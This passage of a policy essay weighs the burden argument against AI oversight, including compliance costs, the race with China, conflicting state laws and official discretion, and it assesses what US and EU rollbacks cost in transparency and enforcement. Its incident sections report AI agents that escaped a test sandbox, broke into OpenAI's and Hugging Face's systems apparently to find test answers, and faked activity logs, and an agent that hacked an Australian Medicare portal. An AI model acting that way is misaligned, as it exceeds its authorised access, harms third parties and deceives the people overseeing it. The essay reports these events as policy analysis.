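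The comparison is rough, because it compares spending with revenue and applies an average number of hours to a small firm, but the difference is large enough to matter. If the hiring tool saves the small firm $5,000 a year, the firm could decide not to use it because the assessment costs $6,768, which is a loss if the tool works well. A frontier developer is very unlikely to cancel a model because of a reporting duty that costs a fraction of a percent of its budget.

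Compliance cost is a weak argument against frontier reporting requirements and a stronger one against broad duties on ordinary users of AI. State lawmakers have partly accepted this distinction. California's frontier law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and neither law targets small developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

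### Evidence on innovation and small firms

Thierer contrasts Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" approach, and credits Congress's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s for American leadership in computing. The comparison is suggestive, but Europe and America differ in many other ways. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri summarizes, attributes most of America's lead to Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets.

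Data protection law provides more direct evidence. *The high price of regulating AI*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, cites multiple studies that associate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with fewer new apps and a more concentrated market. Bradford also accepts that digital rights rules can impose real costs, especially on smaller firms. Similarly, Abiri cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs, and that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Many stopped offering some mortgages or credit lines.

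These findings apply best to AI rules that resemble the laws studied. The GDPR covers almost any organization that handles personal data, so it is a reasonable guide to what might happen if every employer had to assess its hiring software, but not to the effects of a reporting duty for perhaps 15 wealthy companies. The number of new apps is also an incomplete measure of innovation, because some of the apps that never appeared might have been worth little to users or relied on collecting their data.

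Abiri argues that well-designed regulation often speeds innovation up. The evidence for that is mixed too:

- **Regulatory sandboxes.** Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test new products under supervision. Participating firms raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. But these firms needed the regulator's permission to enter the market anyway, so the results show the value of a helpful regulator more than the value of having rules.
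- **Medicines.** The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and reformed the process. Money and deadlines clearly help, but ten months would still be a very long wait for an AI developer that releases a major model every few months.
- **Environmental rules.** Abiri cites an analysis of 58 studies as confirming that these rules consistently encourage innovation. Another review that Abiri cites is more cautious, finding that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. Emissions limits also create demand for cleaner cars, while a duty to report test results creates no comparable market.
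- **Investors.** Abiri presents a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth as early evidence from AI regulation. The survey was about digital assets, the market that includes cryptocurrencies.

Neither side has much evidence about frontier AI. The evidence is stronger that fixed compliance costs hurt small firms most. Governments can reduce that harm with standard forms, free advice or exemptions for low-risk uses.

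### The race with China

Supporters of deregulation often treat speed as a matter of national security. Senator Cruz said in 2025 that America should "outrace" China in innovation and not burden developers with "European-style regulations". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, argued that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies and that Biden hadn't asked whether China would do the same to its own. Nagrath (2026) applies this reasoning to foreign rules in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, arguing that because American firms are the EU's main suppliers of AI, the cost of complying with the AI Act could discourage American investment and make it harder to stay ahead of China.

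The same concern influenced Trump's decision not to sign the May 2026 draft order on reviewing models. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported fears that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and give China the lead. Trump later said the draft "could've been a blocker", according to the Hoover Institution.

Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it works only if three assumptions all hold. The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, but Abiri argues that AI advances spread too quickly for that. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment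 in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Chinese developers benefited from falling computing costs, openly released models and researchers who moved between companies.

Second, the argument assumes that oversight slows developers enough to matter. Abiri points out that China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required security assessments of many public generative AI services, and Baidu reportedly had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months. Abiri also writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once companies had standardized their paperwork. The long delay and the quicker approvals could come from different periods, but they support different conclusions about how much the Chinese rules slow companies.

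Third, a country must gain more security from being first than it loses through fast, lightly supervised development. Abiri doubts this, because rivals soon acquire the same dangerous abilities. Weak oversight would then leave every country more exposed, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, later to biological weapons, and eventually to systems nobody can control. Abiri calls this outcome "mutually assured deregulation."

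The reply refutes the idea of a permanent lead, but a temporary one can still matter. If China is only a few months behind, a delay of a few months could let it overtake America. Some strategists also expect the leader's advantages to compound, which would be more likely if AI speeds up AI research. Abiri's figures are old by the standards of the field, and users' preferences between chatbots are weak evidence of military or cyber abilities. In July 2026 the US testing center judged a leading Chinese model to be about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier.

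A 30-day review would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, and a 90-day review would use up half. Even these fractions overstate the loss, because the company can use the model internally and train the next one while it waits to release the model. Delaying release may slow competitors too, since they can learn from a released model's answers. A review can also make a lead more useful by giving hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems.

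The race is therefore a reason to keep pre-release reviews short and give them firm deadlines. It is a weak reason to end reporting duties, which do not delay release, and it has almost no bearing on whether an employer tells applicants that software ranked them.

### Rules that differ from place to place

The Fortune commentary describes a company selling one hiring tool in several places. California requires it to keep records for four years and test for bias, New York City requires an independent bias audit, and Colorado was going to require an impact assessment. Each jurisdiction defines important terms differently, so the company has to analyze the same product several times. Colorado has since dropped its assessment, but the repeated work is a real problem. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) argues that large firms may be able to absorb such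 costs while startups cannot. Several Democratic governors, including Colorado's Jared Polis and New York's Kathy Hochul, have voiced similar worries about conflicting state laws.

Thierer supports the point by counting more than 1,000 AI bills pending in 2025, but most bills never become law, and some that pass don't concern private companies. Thierer also complains that California and New York will set policy for the whole country, because companies will follow the strictest rule everywhere. Both problems can exist, but each reduces the other. A company that follows California's rule nationwide has one rule to obey, so its complaint is about how strict that rule is or who chose it.

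State laws on frontier models have been converging. New York's law originally differed from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties. The legislature amended it in March 2026 to match California's more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that Illinois's law uses the same scope and definitions and adds an independent audit, so the three laws form one coherent system. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills and international approaches also share their main priorities, though they don't fully agree. A frontier developer can probably reuse most of its compliance work from one state in the next.

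Even where rules do conflict, that is a reason to have a single rule, which could be strict or lenient. Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026) calls for a federal framework that replaces state laws and also avoids "heavy-handed regulation" in advance. The burden of conflicting rules supports replacing state laws, but avoiding heavy-handed regulation needs a separate defense.

### Rules written too early

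In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) proposed a pause on new AI regulation to keep lawmakers from acting prematurely. California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates this risk. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics warned that these thresholds could eventually catch routine models and miss dangerous ones.

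The warning was reasonable, since DeepSeek reported training a very capable model for about $6 million, although its full development costs were probably much higher. But legislators can respond by letting an agency update the limits, setting a date to review them, or choosing duties that depend less on predicting the technology. After SB 1047, state legislators put more weight on transparency and less on liability. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI also published Rinehart's high cost estimates.

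Lawmakers also need a way to learn about AI during a moratorium. If it stops states from collecting incident reports, they may know little more when it ends than when it began. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California as doing the reverse by requiring disclosure first and using what the state learns to decide whether to regulate further. Uncertainty about the technology is therefore a good reason not to fix technical details in a statute, and also a reason to require companies to share information.

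### Existing law

Thierer points out that every state already has general laws that apply to harmful uses of AI and quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's statement that consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws cover AI "just as they would in any other context." These laws are often sufficient for familiar harms.

But general laws protect people only if someone enforces them, and the Trump administration has cut back enforcement against unintended discrimination. A government that relies on old laws instead of passing new ones has an especially strong duty to enforce them. For frontier models, Thierer does not rely on general laws alone, and testified that Congress could consider new federal rules on transparency or liability, provided they are light.

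### Power over disfavored companies

Another objection to oversight, which has become more important since June 2026, is that the power to review AI models is also a power to punish companies and control speech. People use AI to write, argue and make pictures, so an official who can block a model can affect what they say. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

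The main example is the government's use of export controls against Anthropic. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, explains that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the Mythos and Fable models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this too complex to enforce and shut the models down for everyone. Another company had raised the concern about Fable's safeguards, and the government cited verbal evidence but published no test report. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions lifted.

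Thierer, who had opposed AI regulation for years, made the same objection to the federal review, warning that "politically unfavored actors" could suddenly have to withdraw their products. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) also quotes his conclusion that the review was "not voluntary at all." The administration he was criticizing had promised to reduce AI regulation.

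Others with different views on oversight reached similar conclusions. On the day Trump signed the order, ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned that classified criteria could favor established companies and give future administrations leverage over developers. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress, which favors more oversight, called the review voluntary "in name only". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the framework was still secret in October.

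PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites a Politico report that some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, which they had once opposed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need for a formal process". Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the new approach far more damaging than anything Biden had tried, and said it had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Khan had worked on the earlier policy, and his description was too strong, since OpenAI could still release GPT-5.6 to approved partners and Fable was available again by mid-July. Even so, companies had a written reporting duty under Biden, whereas in June 2026 they could not predict what officials would do.

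The objection is sound, but it applies to official discretion. A duty to send test results to Commerce gives officials some leverage, though much less than an unwritten power to take a product off the market. Londoño considers a formal licensing system like the one for medicines deeply flawed and open to political pressure, but better in some ways than the present arrangement, because a regulator has to give technical reasons and companies can appeal. Londoño asks Congress for a statute that applies only to significant risks and limits officials' power. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, would reject mandatory review altogether because it is likely to add little security and significantly harm competition. But the events of June showed that officials can block a model when they are alarmed, even without a formal review.

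### Which remedy each claim supports

The burden argument combines complaints that call for different solutions.

| Claim | Where it is strongest | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance is expensive | Broad duties on small users of AI | Simpler forms and exemptions for low-risk uses |
| Costs favor large firms | Fixed costs, as in banking and data protection | Templates and free advice for small firms |
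| Delay helps China | Long reviews before release | Short reviews with firm deadlines |
| Differing rules multiply costs | Hiring tools and similar products | A common standard |
| Early rules will be wrong | Fixed technical thresholds | Limits that an agency can update, and review dates |
| Existing law is enough | Familiar harms with identifiable victims | Clear guidance and active enforcement |
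| Review gives officials too much power | Secret criteria and improvised bans | Published standards, written reasons and appeals |

The cost of complying with oversight rules is a reason to simplify them, and differences between rules are a reason to adopt a common standard. Neither is a reason to remove a requirement unless its benefits would still be too small to justify its cost after those changes. Showing this requires an estimate of the benefits, which people who argue that oversight is too burdensome seldom provide. Rinehart is more careful than most and says that the costs might be justified.

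The argument is sound in several cases. NHTSA was right to stop collecting duplicate crash reports and monthly forms from companies with no crashes to report. The EU had good reason to postpone requirements that depended on standards that were not yet available, and to look for overlaps between the AI Act and product safety law. The Act's original AI literacy duty was also too vague.

The burden argument fails for the first major rollback, which ended the reporting duty for frontier developers. Commerce estimated that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which comes to about $500,000 at a lawyer's wage. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the cost would be $5 million a year, shared among some of the best-funded companies in the world. The duty did not delay any release, and it would seldom have applied to a small firm. If the questions were too broad, the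 administration could have narrowed them instead of ending the duty.

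## What rollbacks do to transparency, accountability and enforcement

The cost of oversight to companies has to be weighed against the transparency, accountability and enforcement that people lose when a government removes it. Transparency concerns who can learn what about an AI system or its maker, and how soon. Accountability concerns who must explain a decision, and to whom, with the listener able to ask questions and reach a judgment. Enforcement concerns who can impose a consequence, such as a fine, an order to change a product or a ban on selling it.

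A government can provide transparency, accountability or enforcement without the other two. When the National Security Agency reviews an unreleased model, officials learn about the model, but the developer need not justify its choices to anyone outside the review. A legislature can question a company in public and still have no power to fine it. California's lawmakers were careful to write in the findings of SB 53, their 2025 frontier-model law, that greater transparency "can also advance accountability" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). For that to happen, someone needs the authority and time to use the information.

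### Why the effects are hard to isolate

Reported AI incidents reached a record 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The United States began dismantling its federal AI oversight in the same year, but far more people were also using AI, models could do more, and journalists were looking harder for failures. Any of these could have raised the count without a change in policy.

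Several of the lost rules, including Commerce's quarterly reporting rule, Colorado's 2024 act and the EU's high-risk rules, had never taken effect, so their removal could not show up as a rise in harm.

There is also no unaffected country to use as a comparison. The United States and the EU both changed their rules within about 18 months, and the largest developers sell much the same models everywhere, so a rule in one place can affect users in another. Growing risks can also prompt changes in oversight. The Trump administration set up its voluntary review in June 2026 because models had become more dangerous, so a simple comparison over time might wrongly suggest that reviewing models leads to more incidents.

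It is much easier to establish what people are entitled to after a rollback than how the rollback has affected them. The White House budget office's memo no longer requires agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, so claimants have no right to that notice under it. Nobody seems to have the data to show whether more people have wrongly lost benefits as a result.

### What developers disclose

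The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of openness among AI developers. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators and gives one point for each piece of information a company discloses adequately. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the data, labor and computing power used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

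| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public material | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 |

The sharp drop in 2025 is hard to interpret because the researchers had rewritten the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. For example, a company can no longer earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports, half as many as the year before. In 2024, writing a report had prompted companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

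The fall was also uneven. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores dropped by a total of 93 points, with Meta and Mistral accounting for 66 of them. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost only 13 points between them, which stricter indicators could easily explain. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

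Government policy explains little of this directly. The federal reporting duty that Trump revoked sent information to officials, who generally could not publish it, so ending it took nothing from the public record. Mistral, whose score fell furthest, is French. The index covers companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began that August and California's law took effect in January 2026. Companies that no longer expected federal regulation may have seen less reason to disclose information, but competition could have had the same effect. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, because they range so widely, from 14 for xAI to 95 for IBM.

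The index is therefore good evidence of how little companies disclose when they can choose, but only weakly supports the claim that rollbacks reduced disclosure. Most companies publish many test results, but outsiders often cannot reproduce them, and only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release. The US testing center appears to have stopped reporting on American models, which is a greater loss because few independent results can replace its reports.

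### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to reveal their full abilities. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed this in a technical report, attributing most of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models apparently targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to their test.

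| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin passing messages through an internal software store, and OpenAI notices irregular activity |
| Early July | Agents compromise the store and cause an outage |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach without knowing who was responsible |
| Days later | OpenAI announces that its own models did it |
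| August 10 | A California official tells legislators that OpenAI did not have to report the incident |
| Late August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports |
| September | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| October 1 | The attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

No AI law is known to have required OpenAI to tell the US government or the public about the hack. The federal duty to report on the largest models had ended 18 months earlier. California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the office's deputy homeland security director, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone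 or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers dangerously deceptive behavior by a model, unless the behavior happens in a safety evaluation. The agents in this case had faked parts of their activity logs. The exception makes sense for a test meant to provoke deception, but less so when a model leaves the test and attacks another company.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule requires AI developers to disclose that a model escaped, so, as KQED pointed out, other developers' silence does not show that their models have stayed contained. Later disclosures supported that caution. *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached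 other services* (Moon, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement in late July that its agents had breached services besides Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, and the public learned from Reuters, not OpenAI, that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission. They found that around 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. The public therefore got a detailed account of the agents' actions but learned much less about what OpenAI's managers did.

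OpenAI's own report fills in part of that account. It describes the May messages and the July outage. According to the report, the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has yet tested those claims. Bonta's lawsuit came four months after the break-in and was the first known attempt by an American government to make OpenAI answer for it in court.

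Biden's reporting duty might have changed some of this. If the research model exceeded the compute threshold, the company would probably have told Commerce about the training run in April under the proposed quarterly rule, and officials could have asked how it was securing its systems. The company would later have had to report how well the model exploited software flaws. But the duty did not require companies to report an escape promptly, and a small office reading written answers might well have missed the danger. The revocation deprived officials of a chance to ask questions in time, but it did not cause the break-in.

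California Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stronger bill, SB 1047, may have mattered more. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, said it would have covered the incident, though he was running for Congress at the time, partly on this record. The claim about audits is more persuasive, because an auditor with a legal mandate would not have needed OpenAI's permission to ask what the company knew in May.

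### The breach of an Australian government portal

A second OpenAI incident shows why it matters who can demand documents. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

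Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament at a senator's request. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of past agent activity. It told the agency that runs Medicare on September 10, 29 days later, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The agency's security staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discussed it publicly later that month, roughly three months after it happened, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026).

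Both the company and the government were slow, and Australians know this because a senator could press for the papers. Members of the US Congress also asked OpenAI for key records on the Hugging Face attack, with little success. The comparison is imperfect because the Australian papers came from the government's files, not the company's, but they still show when OpenAI knew about the breach. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine that kind of question.

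The Australian government, which had set aside its mandatory guardrails in December 2025, responded to the breach with a taskforce and a rapid review. The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Federal and state enforcement

Counts of laws, such as the more than 131 state AI laws by 2024, are easier to find than counts of enforcement cases, but a law can go unenforced. No complete count of American enforcement actions on AI seems to exist, so the table lists prominent decisions that strengthened or weakened enforcement.

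| Year | Federal government | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | FTC bans Rytr from selling a review-writing service | Colorado passes its AI Act; California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| 2025 | FTC sets aside the Rytr order; the employment agency drops disparate-impact charges | Colorado delays its act; California passes SB 53 |
| 2026 | Commerce restricts Anthropic's models; the Justice Department joins a suit against Colorado's act | Colorado repeals and replaces its act; California investigates and sues OpenAI |

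The federal government has kept some role in overseeing AI, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed. At the end of September, the FTC was also reported to be about to widen an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By early December, however, no federal agency appeared to have penalized OpenAI for the break-ins.

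One reason may be that existing law fits the case badly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that a foreign state behind the same intrusion could expect an indictment or sanctions. But computer crime law mostly punishes people who break in knowingly, and OpenAI did not tell its models to leave the test. A duty to contain dangerous models would apply regardless of intent, but no federal law clearly imposes one.

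State enforcement of AI-specific law is also limited. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53. In February 2026 it alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3 Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required (Fortune, 2026). In September it alleged that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither allegation is known to have led to a fine. The group could make them only because SB 53 has, since 2026, obliged developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

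### What fills the gap

California's SB 53 is the main substitute for the lost federal duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the state ways to check them. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the law sets no standard the framework must meet. Smaller developers of very large models must publish a less detailed report and must also report critical incidents.

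Large developers must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This duty is the most relevant to the Hugging Face case, where an unreleased model did most of the damage. But a company that has not assessed a danger has nothing to summarize, and the same gap weakened Biden's order. The summaries are confidential, and when the state reports on incidents, it must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity or national security, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

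The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, so the threat of bad publicity probably matters more than the fine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

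Legislators had removed some of the stronger parts of the bill before passing it. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also reduced the number of employees the law protects if they report dangers. This loss of protection is serious because the law relies heavily on what companies choose to assess and report, and employees are often the only people who can tell when a report omits something.

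New York and Illinois followed California with laws that AEI also describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois adds the independent audit that California dropped. None of the three states can match the federal government's technical resources. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, often because lawmakers lacked expertise. They also found that the 18 published reports focused more on benefits than on risks.

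State attorneys general can also use general consumer law, which applies to companies of any size and has no compute threshold. They can demand documents, as Bonta did in October, and ask a court to stop a deceptive practice. However, they usually act after the harm has happened, and a company that openly admits a danger may not have deceived anyone.

Private lawsuits have similar limits. They can force a company to hand over internal records, and a business whose systems an AI agent has broken into has a clear injury to sue over. But a plaintiff has to know about the injury, trace it to a developer and pay for lawyers, and a settlement may keep the evidence secret. A risk that has not yet hurt anyone rarely gives grounds to sue.

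Insurers could in principle act as private regulators by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. This works for fires and car accidents because insurers have long records of losses. They have little such data on escaped models, and they can protect themselves by excluding AI from policies, which leaves victims worse off. Damage from the largest disasters would also exceed any policy's limit, and insurers have little reason to prevent damage beyond that limit.

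Foreign rules have more force because the EU's AI Office can enforce testing and reporting duties by withdrawing a model from the EU market. Americans may benefit if the developer fixes a flaw everywhere, but the office has no duty to tell them what it learns and no power over releases in the United States. It is also unclear how far its rules apply to a research model that a company has never put on the market.

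| Substitute | Classified risks | Power to stop a US release | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York frontier laws | Not covered in public reports | None | Lighter duties or none |
| State attorneys general | Little access | Only through a court | Covered |
| Private lawsuits | Little access | Only through a court, and rarely in advance | Covered, but may be unable to pay |
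| Insurers | No access | None, though they can refuse cover | Covered if they buy insurance |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | No access to US tests | None | Covered, with fewer duties for less capable models |

Classified risks are the hardest for anyone outside the federal government to oversee. If a National Security Agency test shows that a model can disable a power grid, a state official or a judge will probably never see the result. Substitutes for federal oversight, such as state regulators and courts, do better at policing ordinary deception and making companies publish their plans, where much of the evidence is public.

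### The cost of repeated reversals

Companies also lose when governments keep changing the rules, especially those that prepared early and spent money that competitors saved by doing nothing. A business subject to Colorado's 2024 act has had to plan for three start dates and two versions of the law. Makers of certified health software set up model cards for a duty that will have lasted about two years. Some of this work is still useful, since a company that has tested its tool for errors understands it better whatever the law requires.

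When governments reverse rules, companies learn to wait before complying. Suppose that preparing a hiring tool for the EU's high-risk rules costs €30,000. A maker that waits pays nothing if lawmakers postpone the rules, because tools already on sale when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the rules start on time, it loses €50,000 through rushed work and missed sales. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of a postponement is above 40%. After the delay of July 2026, more makers may put the chance that high, and if enough of them wait, lawmakers will hear again that industry is not ready.

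Uncertainty about policy can hurt even companies that favor light regulation, and Abiri argues that clear rules reduce it. In June 2026, for example, the administration announced a voluntary review, blocked Anthropic's models and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved. PYMNTS, citing Politico, reported that industry representatives were wary of asking the White House what its policy was, in case it responded with export controls. One adviser to the large developers compared the situation to "walking on eggshells". Companies that are wary of asking about a policy cannot easily hold the government to account for it.

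Sudden changes disrupt companies whether a government is removing rules or restoring them. If a new government restored every lost rule in its first month, companies that had adapted to their removal would have to adjust again. Fixed transition periods and rules passed with support from both parties would reduce this disruption, but they would also make a bad rule slower to fix.

### The view that little was lost

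Defenders of the rollbacks can argue that the old oversight was too weak for its loss to matter much. The evidence mostly supports them on what the public could learn about frontier models. Biden's reporting duty produced one known survey, whose results went to officials, and the duty could not stop a release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the testing center's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier developers. Agencies kept poor inventories of their own AI before 2025. Even SB 53, which had not been rolled back, did not require a company to report that its models had broken into another company's systems.

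The argument is much weaker for people affected by ordinary decisions, because the rollbacks removed protections and information that already existed. The federal safeguards on agencies' use of AI had been due since December 2024, and a right to learn that software contributed to a denial of benefits is useful even if an agency keeps its inventory badly. The employment agency could demand data on unintended discrimination, which a rejected applicant can seldom do. Commenters told the government that hospital staff who buy software did read the model cards.

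A weak rule can also be strengthened, which the argument overlooks. California's legislators learned in August that their definition of an incident was too narrow, because the law was in force when the incident happened and an official had to explain why it did not apply. That same month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), although it had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Federal officials could not make a similar correction because they had no reporting rule.
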